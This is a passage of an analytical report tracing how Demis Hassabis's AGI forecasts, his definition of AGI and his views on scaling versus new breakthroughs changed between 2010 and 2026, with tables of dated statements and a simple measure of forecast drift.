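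Hassabis's margin of one year either side is very tight for a technology that nobody has built. Legg's 90% interval in 2009 was 18 years wide, and although an interval should narrow as the date gets nearer, this is a large reduction. In the same conversation, Hassabis complained that some of his peers were "way too certain". He did say "maybe" before his own date, so he may have meant a rounded best guess. If he meant it as a real range, he was more certain than most of the people he was criticising.

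He also told Levin that "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out" had turned out to be happening already. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Stebbings only weeks earlier. One possible explanation, which no longer worked by the autumn, is that agents and the use of software tools arrived sooner than he expected, while his date for AGI, which also needs things that don't exist yet, stayed about the same.

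Hassabis expressed urgency twice in the summer without giving a date. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him in July on a "precious window before AGI arrives", and in August he described AGI as "close at hand" in his memo to staff on leaving the chief executive's job. In the October profile that Mint reprinted, he shortened his range to two to three years, the change he was referring to when he spoke of "updating nearer and nearer".

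In late October 2026, Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. This is the latest dated forecast in the record and the only one that clearly differs from 2030. Tom's Guide correctly converted it to 2028 or 2029, but its headline had him predicting AGI by 2028. Even the last day of 2028 would be near the early end of his range. Headlines tend to keep the earliest year of a range, so a reader who followed Hassabis only through them would think he had changed his forecast more than he has.

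It is less clear why he changed his forecast. 澎湃新闻 links the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May and says its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. But that system is specialised, so its progress is weak evidence about general intelligence.

Self-improvement is a better candidate for why Hassabis brought his date forward. In May he told Axios that he saw only "soft self-improvement", with coding agents making engineers much more productive. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports a stronger claim that his successor, Kavukcuoglu, had made by the end of November: models were increasingly helping to develop newer models, and this was behind the recent leap in their abilities. If Hassabis saw the same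 thing inside Google during the summer, he had a technical reason to change his date. Kavukcuoglu was promoting new Gemini models at the time, so his account needs some discounting too.

Hassabis admitted that he chose urgent phrases, such as "the foothills of the singularity", to get attention. By the singularity he means the era of transformation that he expects AGI to bring. This doesn't show that he adjusted his dates for effect. But wanting to sound urgent also gives him a reason to prefer the near end of a range, and this applies more to the October forecast than to "five to ten years".

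| Date | Source | What he said | Implied date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Bove | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | About 2026 to 2033 | Loose range |
| Feb 2024 | Patel | "on track" for a 20-year project begun in 2010 | 2030 | Progress against a plan |
| Feb 2024 | Patel | "wouldn't be surprised" by AGI-like systems "within the next decade" | By early 2034 | Loose remark |
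| Mar 2025 | Press report | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Range |
| June 2025 | Levy | "maybe 50% chance" in the next five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Median, given as a range |
| July 2025 | Fridman | 50% in the next five years, "so by 2030 let's say" | 2030 | Median |
| Dec 2025 | Tom's Guide, citing Axios | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 | Range, second-hand |
| Spring 2026 | Stebbings | "Not really" closer than he once thought | None | Comparison with his earlier view |
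| Apr 2026 | 澎湃新闻 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | Strong odds, in translation |
| May 2026 | McDowell | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | Range |
| May 2026 | Axios | Around 2030, with 2029 possible | 2030 | Best guess, paraphrased |
| July 2026 | TechRadar | "precious window before AGI arrives" | None | Loose remark |
| Aug 2026 | Memo to staff | "close at hand" | None | Loose remark |
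| Oct 2026 | Mint | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Range, paraphrased |
| Uncertain | *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* | "probably three to five years away" | Depends on the interview's date | Range |

### How fast the date moved

A simple measure helps to compare these statements. Call it drift:

drift = (later implied date − earlier implied date) ÷ (years between the two statements)

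A drift of 0 means that the forecaster kept predicting the same calendar year. A drift of +1 means that AGI was always the same number of years away, as in Hassabis's joke about 20-year projects. A negative drift means that the predicted date moved earlier. The years remaining until AGI change each year by the drift minus one, so with a drift of 0, AGI gets one year closer every year without any change to the forecast. In this sense, Hassabis could truthfully tell Stebbings that AGI was not arriving sooner than he once thought, even though it was 16 years nearer than in 2010.

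| Earlier statement | Later statement | Change in implied date | Time between | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year project, 2010: 2030 | July 2025: 2030 | 0 | 15 years | 0 |
| 20-year project, 2010: 2030 | Oct 2026: about 2029 | −1 year | 16 years | −0.06 |
| Suleyman, Dec 2016: 2036 or later | Hassabis, July 2025: 2030 | −6 years or more | 8.6 years | −0.7 or below |
| Outer limit, May 2023: 2033 | Outer limit, Dec 2025: 2035 | +2.6 years | 2.6 years | +1 |
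| Three to five years, May 2026 | Two to three years, Oct 2026 | −13 months at the centre | 5 months | −2.6 |

By Hassabis's own account, his predicted date for AGI did not move for 15 years, and the October 2026 forecast barely changes that. Measured from Suleyman's estimate instead, DeepMind's publicly stated date moved earlier by about eight months a year, or slightly more if the period runs to October 2026. The true shift could be larger still, because "at least a couple of decades" has no upper limit.

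Both calculations are correct and use the same later statement, so they differ only because of their baselines. Over a 15-year gap, each extra year in the 2010 forecast lowers the drift by about 0.07, so if the founders had expected to need 30 years, the drift would be −0.67 instead of 0. Hassabis looks consistent if the baseline is his own memory of a plan, which Legg's writings support, and inconsistent if it is a dated public statement made by someone else.

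Legg's writings give a cleaner test because he made both of his statements himself and put odds on them. In 2011, his median was about 2027. His later median, for minimal AGI, was 2028, a drift of less than +0.1 years per calendar year. That is impressively steady, but "human-level" in 2011 and "minimal" now may not describe the same system, so part of the steadiness could come from the change in label.

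Whether Hassabis's 2010 baseline deserves the same trust depends on how much of Legg's view he shared, which was probably a good deal. He was building a company with Legg, had gone to the Singularity Summit to find an investor who was impatient for AGI, and has told several interviewers the same story. It is much more likely that he had no exact number in mind and later adopted Legg's, rounded to 20 years, than that he privately expected AGI in 2060. If so, his outlook on dates was roughly steady, but the calculated change is exactly zero partly because of rounding.

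The three remarks in the row for 2023 to 2025 each sound as if Hassabis expected AGI fairly soon, but the dates they imply get later. "Within a decade" means a later year each time it is repeated, so his latest plausible date went from 2033 to 2034 to 2035. His earliest date moved further, from about 2026 ("a few years" in 2023) to 2030 ("five years" in 2025). Going by the ranges alone, he became less bullish in the first two and a half years after ChatGPT. That counts against the simplest commercial explanation, under which his dates should have moved earlier as soon as Google needed to catch up with OpenAI.

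Hassabis's remarks in 2025 and May 2026 agree, but "around 2030" is imprecise enough that his estimate could have moved by a year or more in either direction between them. Someone whose best guess shifted from late 2031 to early 2029, for example, could use the phrase throughout.

The October 2026 figure calls for the opposite caution, because short gaps exaggerate small changes. Over five months, a one-year difference in how someone rounds a forecast changes the drift by 2.4. Some of the apparent movement also comes from the passage of time. Three to five years from May 2026 means May 2029 to May 2031, and by October those dates were only 2.6 to 4.6 years away, so an unchanged forecast would have sounded shorter. After allowing for this, the near end of his range moved earlier by about seven months and the far end by about 19. The main change was that he no longer expected that AGI might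 take until 2030 or 2031.

This is a substantial change from 15 months earlier, when he had given even odds for 2030. It also came after Kavukcuoglu had taken over the daily running of the lab, so Hassabis no longer had to defend the date as head of the team that would have to meet it. But he still worked for Alphabet, which still benefited if people believed that AGI was close and that Google would be among the first to build it.

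## What did he mean by AGI, and did the meaning change?

Hassabis's forecast of AGI around 2030 has stayed the same only if he still means the same thing by "AGI". If he had kept the date but lowered his standard for AGI, he would have become less optimistic about progress, and if he had raised it, more optimistic. He told Fridman in July 2025 that his standard was "quite a high bar and always has been". His wording since 2022 mostly supports this, but he said too little on record before then to check the "always".

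### From "solve intelligence" to matching the brain

In the 2010s Hassabis mostly described AGI by how he would build it. The goal of solving intelligence, which he was still quoting at the Stanford Graduate School of Business in 2026, includes no test for when someone has reached it. In 2016 he told Byford that DeepMind's founding principle was that an intelligent system had to be general and had to learn "from the ground up". That excludes Deep Blue, because people wrote its rules, but it doesn't set a level of ability. DeepMind's Atari program learned from the ground up and could master many games, but it was nowhere near a human mind.

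The closest he came to a test in that interview was a robot that cleans up a house. He said no programmer can write out the solution in advance, because every house is different and changes from day to day. Most adults can do this job, so it would be a modest standard. Two years later he told Whipple that AI might make a Nobel-worthy discovery, which hardly any human does. He did not offer either as a definition of AGI. But Fridman opened their 2022 conversation by recalling that Hassabis had already named an AI winning a Nobel Prize as a benchmark for solving intelligence. This is the best evidence that the higher standard predates the commercial race, although Fridman did not say when Hassabis had made the remark.

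In that conversation, Hassabis said he wanted to test systems on "maybe thousands, perhaps even millions of tasks" covering the whole of human thought, and see whether they reached human level. DeepMind had recently built Gato, a single program that could do many kinds of task, which may be why he thought about the number of tasks. He added that a machine able to "match or exceed human cognitive capabilities", including actions and creativity as well as language, would be a true intelligence. Fridman favoured the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a conversation whether a machine or a person is replying. Hassabis thought Alan Turing had meant it in 1950 as a thought experiment, because Turing never specified what the judge should know or how long the judge would have. He recalled that, about a decade earlier, people had claimed that a simple program pretending to be a child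 had passed.

He was vaguer in February 2024. Patel asked him for a date without asking him to define AGI, and Hassabis answered by talking about "AGI-like systems". He then mentioned "the first nascent AGI systems or proto-AGI systems", which might help to design their successors, and elsewhere in the interview he spoke of "the final AGI system". He seems to have expected early versions that would fall short of the final one. His remark about the next decade applied to AGI-like systems, so on a strict reading it allowed full AGI to come later.

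Hassabis gave his fullest definition in July 2025, when Fridman asked how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. He said AGI must match "the cognitive functions that the brain has". He considers the brain roughly a general Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and he pointed to modern civilisation as evidence of how general it is. He said that all current systems had "jagged intelligence", excellent at some things and badly flawed at others, which would not count as AGI, and that they also lacked true invention. The standard is stricter than it sounds, because civilisation is the work of billions of brains, and no individual can do everything that some human can.

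At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, restated Hassabis's target as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit. Hassabis accepted this and said that one thing still missing was the ability to come up with the question or hypothesis in the first place. In the podcast version of the session, Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety for the Forum, described AGI differently, saying it could be seen as a jagged form of intelligence, superhuman in some areas and limited in others. By that standard, AGI could arrive years before any system met Hassabis's.

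### "The foothills of the singularity"

Hassabis ended Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (*Google talks ‘singularity’ while scaling up agentic AI for enterprises*, 2026). A few hours later, he told Albergotti about the line: "We debated it back and forth" (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, 2026).

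The singularity usually means the point at which machines start to improve themselves, perhaps faster than people can follow. According to Techyes (2026), however, Hassabis told Bloomberg a few months before the conference that "the singularity is another word for a full AGI arriving", which is not what the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil meant by it. By his definition, being in the foothills means only that AGI is a few years away, as he was already forecasting. Under the usual definition, the phrase suggests that runaway self-improvement is beginning, which goes well beyond the "soft" self-improvement he described to Axios that month.

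Hassabis's definition of AGI hadn't changed, but he had given a famous word a narrower meaning that most of his audience would not know, so the misunderstanding was predictable. By August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) used the word in its usual sense and reported AI's leaders as saying that the technology had "arrived at a threshold".

### The four tests

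In July 2025 Hassabis proposed four ways of testing for AGI, two to find gaps in a system's abilities and two to show that it can invent.

He described a "brute force test" of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do. A pass would show that the system was consistent, but someone has to choose the tasks and the people to compare it with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, works out much of what this would take. It divides human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes keeping the tasks private, because a system that saw the answers in training could pass from memory, and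 having outsiders check the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions.

Burnell and colleagues concluded that existing tests aren't good enough. They leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the better tests are public. Collecting human scores would also take a lot of work. If the battery had 20,000 tasks and each took ten minutes, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to complete it, or over a year and a half of full-time work. The organisers would have to split the tasks among many people, so "human level" would be a composite that no single person had achieved.

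Hassabis would also give the system to a few hundred of the world's leading experts, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, for a month or two. If none of them found an obvious flaw, he would be "pretty confident" that it was fully general. This is a severe test, and any human would fail it. If 300 experts worked independently and each had only a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that none of them would find one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Fridman objected that experts would soon take a system's strengths for granted and focus on whatever it did badly, and that people have obvious weaknesses too. Hassabis agreed that he would look for positive signs as well, but he didn't say what makes a flaw obvious.

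One positive sign of AGI would be a system repeating Einstein's discoveries. In the version of this test that Hassabis described to Fridman, the system's knowledge would stop at 1900, and it would have to produce both special relativity, the 1905 theory of space and time, and general relativity, the 1915 theory of gravity. Passing would be strong evidence that the system could invent, because it could not have read the answer. Since physicists already know the answer, the test also avoids the slow experiments that Hassabis said at Davos may be needed to check a new idea in natural science.

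The test would be hard to run fairly. LLMs need enormous amounts of text, and comparatively little writing survives from before 1900, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little to learn from. Developers would have to remove every modern footnote and later edition, and avoid hinting at the answer. Hassabis told Fridman that "picking the right question is the hardest part of science", and asking the system to reconcile the laws of motion with the behaviour of light would do that part for it.

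The other positive sign would be inventing a game as deep, beautiful and elegant as Go. Hassabis distinguished this from finding a surprising move within the game, as AlphaGo did in 2016 with Move 37 of its second game against Lee. He said that 2025's systems would not know how to turn so vague an instruction into a problem they could solve, so passing this test would show that a system could set its own goals as well as reach them. The result would be hard to judge. Researchers could partly measure a game's depth by training programs to play it and checking how long they kept improving, but its beauty is a matter of taste, and people have had more than 2,000 years to judge Go. Burnell and colleagues say that creativity in general is hard to judge for the same reason, since people disagree about quality, especially when a work is entirely new.

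Hassabis said a system would probably need to do several things like this, in more than one field, and also pass the consistency checks.

### The company's own levels

Two years before that interview, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg but not Hassabis, had published a different standard. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) graded systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. The researchers reviewed nine definitions, including OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and argued that a good definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works inside. Their standard required the ability to learn new skills but not to perform physical tasks.

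| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems, September 2023 | Specialised examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None | Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None | Imagen, an image generator |
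| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | None | AlphaFold, AlphaZero |

Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI best matched many earlier definitions, including Legg's. Hassabis's bar is higher in two respects. First, he wants no holes in the system's abilities, whereas they require good performance on most tasks and expect the required share to be very high but "probably not" 100%, because individual people are uneven too. Second, the Competent level needs only the skill of a typical trained adult, whereas a person who invented relativity or Go would be far above the 99th percentile. Hassabis's AGI would therefore be at least Competent at everything and beyond Exceptional at invention, which matches none of their levels.

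Hassabis agrees with Morris and colleagues about judging systems by results. He defines AGI by reference to the brain, but he requires the brain's functions, and none of his four tests depends on how the system works. But he did not mention the levels when Fridman asked for his definition, and he treated AGI as a single threshold. Anyone who applies his company's published scale to his forecast date will misread him, because the level called Competent AGI could arrive well before 2030 without proving him wrong. The choice of definition can matter more than any forecast. For example, Morris and colleagues cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGI because they were so general.

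Burnell and colleagues' later framework is closer to Hassabis on breadth, since a serious weakness in any one of the ten faculties would count against a system. But they left out creativity because it may be too difficult to measure objectively. They also compare systems with ordinary adults. A sample of several thousand adults would almost certainly include nobody who had rewritten the foundations of physics, so scoring above 99% of them would be no evidence that a system could do it.

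### Would a system that passed in 2022 pass in 2025?

Suppose a system attempts 10,000 tasks of the kind Hassabis described in 2022 and reaches human level on 9,800 of them. He never gave a pass mark, but 98% would probably meet Morris and colleagues' definition. If most of the 200 failures involve learning a new skill from a few examples, the system is still jagged by his 2025 standard, because at least one of several hundred experts with a month or two to test it would surely try to teach it a new skill and see it fail.

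If its developers fixed the weakness and the system reached human level on all 10,000 tasks, it would pass the 2022 test on any reading, and perhaps withstand the experts' scrutiny too. It could still be unable to get from the physics of 1900 to relativity. A task is useful in a test battery only if a sample of people can do it and an examiner can mark the answers. Finding a new question worth asking meets neither condition.

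A system could pass Hassabis's 2022 test and fail his 2025 one. His tests had become harder, but it is less clear that his definition had, because in 2022 he had already included creativity in what a true intelligence must match. A large battery of tests wasn't a good way to measure it. His 2022 remarks make it more likely that he had found better tests for the same definition, in which case his forecast was as steady as it looked. If he had instead raised the bar, then giving even odds for 2030 in 2025 meant that he expected more progress in the same time.

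### Moving the goalposts

A critic could say that such a high bar protects the forecast from being proved wrong. AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, but if the definition of AGI always includes whatever the latest systems can't do, AGI can remain a few years away indefinitely. Hassabis also benefits from a high bar because it lets him deny that any rival has beaten Google to AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, makes a milder version of this criticism about the levels framework. Because the framework has several levels, nobody can dismiss a system's progress by changing a single threshold. But there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and Google DeepMind remains closely involved in both. The paper treats this as a weakness of governance, not as evidence of bad faith. Hassabis's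 own standard is more open to this criticism because it is a single threshold that he can change in any interview.

Still, the record gives little sign that Hassabis has deliberately made his standard for AGI harder to meet. People who do that usually drop a test once machines pass it, but he set the Turing test aside before ChatGPT existed. By September 2023, Morris and colleagues had written that LLMs passed some versions of it. His interest in Nobel-level discoveries also came before chatbots made AI's lack of inventiveness obvious. His emphasis on jaggedness is newer, but hardly any system before LLMs was broad enough to have that problem.

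The best defence of a high bar is that forecasts can be compared only if they are about the same thing. If Hassabis had switched to Competent AGI as systems approached that level, he could have made his forecast come true by changing the definition. But this defence requires a fixed bar, and his tests are not fixed. He gave Fridman 1900 as the cut-off for the relativity test, but later press reports put it at 1901 or 1911. The 1911 version is much easier, because special relativity was by then six years old and Einstein had published his first steps towards the general theory. None of the four tests has a pass mark, so two careful judges could examine the same system in 2030 and disagree about whether Hassabis had been right.

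## Did he think scaling alone would be enough?

Hassabis's view of how to build AGI could have changed even if his date and standard for it did not. Since ChatGPT, the main argument about method has been over the scaling hypothesis. Patel put a strong form of it to him in 2024, that enough computing power and varied enough data will produce intelligence. People usually summarise Hassabis's answer as scaling plus "one or two more breakthroughs", and he used almost those words in 2025 and 2026. In 2018 he had put the number of breakthroughs needed at between six and twelve.

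### The bet of the 2010s

Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind's founders settled on three kinds of algorithm: reinforcement learning, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and search (looking ahead through possible moves). All three were general, would improve with more computing power and needed little hand-written knowledge. The founders blamed the failures of the 1990s on programs full of experts' hand-written rules, which turned out to be wrong or too rigid.

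In this account, scale was part of the plan from the start, and Hassabis said much the same before LLMs made scaling fashionable. *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, quotes him saying that DeepMind's techniques needed a lot of computing power, which graphics chips were starting to provide.

The founders also took ideas from the brain. Hassabis told Ford that the brain learns partly by reinforcement. Dopamine neurons track the gap between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and the brain adjusts its connections to match. When a method isn't working, a lab can't easily tell whether the idea is wrong or needs another two years. The brain's example gave Hassabis, as a manager, a reason to persist with reinforcement learning. He reasoned that the method must work at scale, since the brain already uses it that way, and he thought it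 looked "sufficient once you scale it up enough".

That is a scaling hypothesis of his own, although it is about learning from rewards, not predicting text. He qualified it heavily, saying that many technical problems were unsolved and that an intelligent system would also need to learn from examples and from unrewarded exploration. The argument also has a weakness. Some form of reinforcement learning works at scale in the brain, alongside everything else that evolution put there, but that doesn't show that the versions engineers had written would work at scale too.

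In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Neuron, 2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and two other DeepMind researchers wrote that AI and neuroscience had drifted apart, and argued that a better understanding of biological brains would help people build intelligent machines. Their review covered problems that are still on Hassabis's list, including continual learning, which means learning new things without losing old ones.

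Experience replay was one idea the lab borrowed from neuroscience. DeepMind's Atari program stored moments from past games and learned from them again later, similar to how the brain seems to replay recent events during rest. Hassabis also told Patel that attention, the ability to pick out the relevant parts of an input, drew partly on the study of the brain. DeepMind published early papers on attention, but he conceded that Google's transformer was the "nicer and more general" design.

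He never wanted to copy the brain in detail. He agreed with Ford that aircraft designers had learned from birds without building flapping wings, and he thought 99% of the neuroscience literature was useless to an AI researcher. Still, neuroscientists were the largest group at DeepMind in 2018. By 2024 he described neuroscience mostly as a past influence, a source of clues "in the earlier days" that had inspired the work "at least in a soft way".

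### From a dozen breakthroughs to one or two

The only estimate found from the 2010s of how many breakthroughs were missing comes from a talk in September 2018. Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018) quotes Hassabis calling deep learning "definitely not enough to solve AI" and only one component, with "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs" also needed. The centre that runs Mind Matters promotes the idea that humans are exceptional, so it had a reason to choose his most sceptical remark. But the words are quoted directly from Nick Heath's article for TechRepublic, which VSoft Systems' *Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis* (2018) reposted on 25 September.

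That December he told VentureBeat what was missing (*Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis*, 2018). DeepMind had a "neuroscience roadmap" of abilities that a human-level system would need, including transfer learning (using what was learned in one area to get started in another), concepts, imagination, planning, language and symbolic reasoning. He also complained about how slowly machines learned. According to VentureBeat, AlphaZero needed about 700,000 training steps of 4,096 board positions each to beat a human. That is roughly 2.9 billion positions, which would take a person 91 years to see at one per second, nonstop.

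Other researchers who believed in neural networks also expected to need new ideas. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who then worked part-time at Google, told VentureBeat that relying on vast computation didn't appeal to him and that researchers needed better insights. In November 2020 he said that deep learning would be able to do everything, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", according to Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*. He gave the transformer as an example of such a breakthrough. Hassabis's estimate of six to twelve was therefore not especially pessimistic for its time.

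Between September 2018 and January 2026, Hassabis's estimate of how many breakthroughs AGI still required fell by about seven and a half, using the midpoint of each range, or about one a year. At that pace, the last one or two would arrive by the middle of 2027, but in January 2026 he still put AGI five to ten years away. He evidently did not use the number to estimate the time left, and he may think the remaining problems are the hardest.

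The number could have fallen because researchers made some of the breakthroughs, because scaling made some of them unnecessary, or because he started to count only the very largest ideas. His explanation in 2024 supports the second possibility.

### "Necessary, but probably insufficient"

In February 2024 Hassabis told Patel that large models were "clearly a necessary, but probably insufficient component" of AGI. He wanted to add the kind of search AlphaGo used, which chatbots lacked. Like the neural network that guided AlphaGo's search, an LLM is good at predicting what is likely to come next but has no separate procedure for comparing plans.

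Hassabis treats scaling and search as complementary because a more accurate model makes search more efficient. Suppose someone asks for a rail journey through five countries in a week. An LLM working alone writes a plausible itinerary from beginning to end. A system that adds search would draft many itineraries, use the model to predict where each would go wrong, and drop the ones with missed connections. With a more accurate model, the search would spend less time on hopeless plans.

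Patel pointed out that a page of reasoning, unlike a game of Go, has no winner, so it's unclear what the system should learn from. Hassabis accepted that goals are harder to specify in the real world but thought scientific problems usually offer something to measure.

He had also given reinforcement learning a smaller role. He still saw no theoretical reason why a system couldn't learn everything from scratch, as AlphaZero did for board games. But he thought it much quicker to start with a model that had absorbed the web, and that large models would probably be part of the final AGI system. In 2018 he treated language as one milestone among several, but by 2024 he saw a model trained largely on text as the foundation for everything else. This is the clearest change in his technical outlook, and it came after other companies had shown how well such models worked.

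He admitted that large models had surprised him, calling them "almost unreasonably effective" and saying they clearly had some form of concepts and abstractions. He added that five or more years earlier he would have said this might need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps something closer to how the brain works. This fits what he told VentureBeat in 2018, that systems needed something like concepts before they could transfer knowledge efficiently.

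Hassabis kept part of his old view and thought AI might still need a new method to learn explicit, neat concepts. A child who understands even numbers can state the rule and apply it to a number of any length, whereas a model may get nearly every case right without having such a rule.

He was also surprised by how much models trained only on text had learned about the physical world. He guessed that the people who rate a model's answers during training pass on some of their own experience, and that language may contain more grounding (the connection between words and the things they refer to) than linguists had thought.

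Hassabis said "no one knows" whether scaling would eventually hit a wall, and that labs should test it. He warned against treating scaling as automatic, because researchers have to adjust the training recipe at each new size. He therefore thought that about ten times more computing power was the largest sensible step between generations. Researchers can often use much smaller models to predict a big model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. But skills such as mathematics don't always improve in proportion as the loss falls.

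He described half of the lab's effort as scaling and half as inventing the next architectures and algorithms, telling Fridman in July 2025 that "maybe about half our resources" went on new ideas. The fraction is hard to check because he has never said whether it refers to staff, money or chips. Scaling and invention are also hard to separate. He told Patel that an invention is only useful if it scales and that some of the most valuable ideas fail in small experiments. Testing new ideas therefore uses a lot of the same computing power as scaling old ones.

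### Even odds, and then a lean

By July 2025 Hassabis was less sure that scaling would fall short. He told Fridman it was "kind of 50/50 whether new things are needed", and that there was a lot more room to scale pre-training, post-training and inference all at once. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of data. Post-training refines the model with feedback and rewards. Inference is the stage when people use the finished model, and scaling it means giving the model longer to work on each answer.

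The third kind of scaling makes it difficult to compare his 2025 view with his 2024 one. In 2024 he had listed chains of reasoning among the things that large models still lacked. By 2025 "thinking" systems that produced such chains were on sale, and he counted giving them more time as scaling. His estimate may have moved to 50/50 because one of the missing inventions had arrived, not because he had gained faith in size alone.

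He also gave Fridman a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Let *a* be the chance of AGI by 2030 if existing methods are enough, and *b* the chance if they aren't. Then 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.5, so *a* + *b* = 1, and he could not consistently have been confident about both routes. If he was 80% confident of AGI by 2030 given that scaling alone was enough, he could give only a 20% chance to finding the missing idea and using it in time. If he put that second chance at 40%, then even methods that were good enough had a 40% chance of taking longer than five years.

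In *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, an interview at Davos in January 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz suggested that the LLM itself might be the limit. Hassabis said he definitely believed that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", a number he had raised with Fridman only as an open question. Asked to choose, he would "probably" side with those who thought scaling existing ideas wouldn't be enough. So in two years he went from "probably insufficient" to even odds and back to a slight lean against scaling. Changes that small could easily come from how each question was worded.

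He was much firmer about the importance of large models themselves. He told Kantrowitz he was sure they would be the key component of AGI, and that the only debate was whether they would be the only one. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, disagrees and thinks LLMs are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

In the spring he told Stebbings that returns from scaling were "still very substantial" although "a bit less" than at the start. In those months he also said that computing power was the main bottleneck and that the industry seemed to have found the right technical path. Both remarks sound closer to the view that scaling alone is enough. But a lab could be short of computing power because it needs large experiments to test its ideas, even if what it needs most is a new idea.

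### The missing capabilities

Hassabis has been more consistent about the problems that remain than about how many breakthroughs they will take.

| When | Source | Gaps he named | Big new ideas needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2018 | Mind Matters | Language, maths and logic; learning from less data | Six to twelve |
| 2018 | Ford | Concepts, transfer learning, language, manipulating symbols | No count |
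| Dec 2018 | VentureBeat | Transfer learning, concepts, imagination, planning, language, symbolic reasoning, "maybe creativity" | No count |
| Feb 2024 | Patel | Planning and search, memory of past conversations, personalisation, imagination, factual accuracy | Probably some |
| Jan 2025 | Kantrowitz | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, invention | No count |
| July 2025 | Fridman | Consistency, invention | 50/50 whether any |
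| Dec 2025 | *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* | Continual learning, world models | No count |
| Jan 2026 | Kantrowitz | Continual learning, memory, efficient use of context, long-term reasoning and planning | Maybe one or two |
| Spring 2026 | The Decoder | Continual learning, long-term planning, memory, consistency | "Several major advances", in the reporter's words |

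The January 2025 list comes from the interview in which Hassabis said AGI was "probably three to five years away", which meant 2028–2030. Kantrowitz (2025) published the interview on 23 January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*.

Since 2018, Hassabis has stopped mentioning gaps in language understanding, symbol manipulation, concepts and transfer learning, though he doesn't necessarily consider them all closed. LLMs plainly dealt with most of language understanding, and he has said that concepts emerged without the new algorithm he expected. Transfer learning is less clear. He told Patel that training a model on code can improve its general reasoning, but that he wanted much more evidence of this kind.

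Of the abilities Hassabis said AI still lacked, planning has stayed on his list the longest. In 2018 he talked about imagining future scenarios, and in 2026 about plans that run for years. His example to Kantrowitz was a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. Such a plan is hierarchical because the student has to break the distant goal into smaller ones, such as choosing a course and passing exams, and then decide what to read tonight. Hassabis said that systems could plan over one timescale but not across several.

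Continual learning is now the gap he mentions most. An LLM learns during training, then stays fixed while people use it. If an office assistant built on one is told on Monday that a client has changed her name, it can use the new name while the correction is in its input, but a separate conversation on Friday starts from the old name unless some other program saved a note. Continuing to train the model is risky because neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. Hassabis said that AlphaZero and its relatives had learned on top of existing knowledge in games, but that doing the same for a general model in the real world had "not been cracked yet".

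Memory is a related problem. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and developers have mostly dealt with forgetting by making the window longer. Hassabis would rather have a system store only what matters, as the brain does. People usually remember the decision from a meeting last year, and perhaps the argument, but not every sentence. He wanted an assistant to have the same kind of memory of what a user had told it a hundred conversations ago.

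The inconsistency Hassabis calls jaggedness is easiest to notice when a question is reworded. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said that systems could be amazing when asked one way and fail at "quite elementary things" when asked slightly differently. A person who can work out the change from a £20 note can usually do it whether the question is posed as a sum or a story about a shop.

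A world model is a system's internal picture of how things behave, which it can use to predict what will happen next. People know that a full glass pushed off a table will probably shatter and spill. A robot needs this sort of knowledge to predict the results of several ways of clearing the table and choose one that doesn't break the glass.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz in 2026 that he would add physical intelligence, the control that athletes have over their bodies, to the requirements for AGI. *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that he told a summit in New Delhi in February that AI was far less efficient than the brain. Neither problem is new, but both make it harder to believe that one or two ideas will be enough for AGI.

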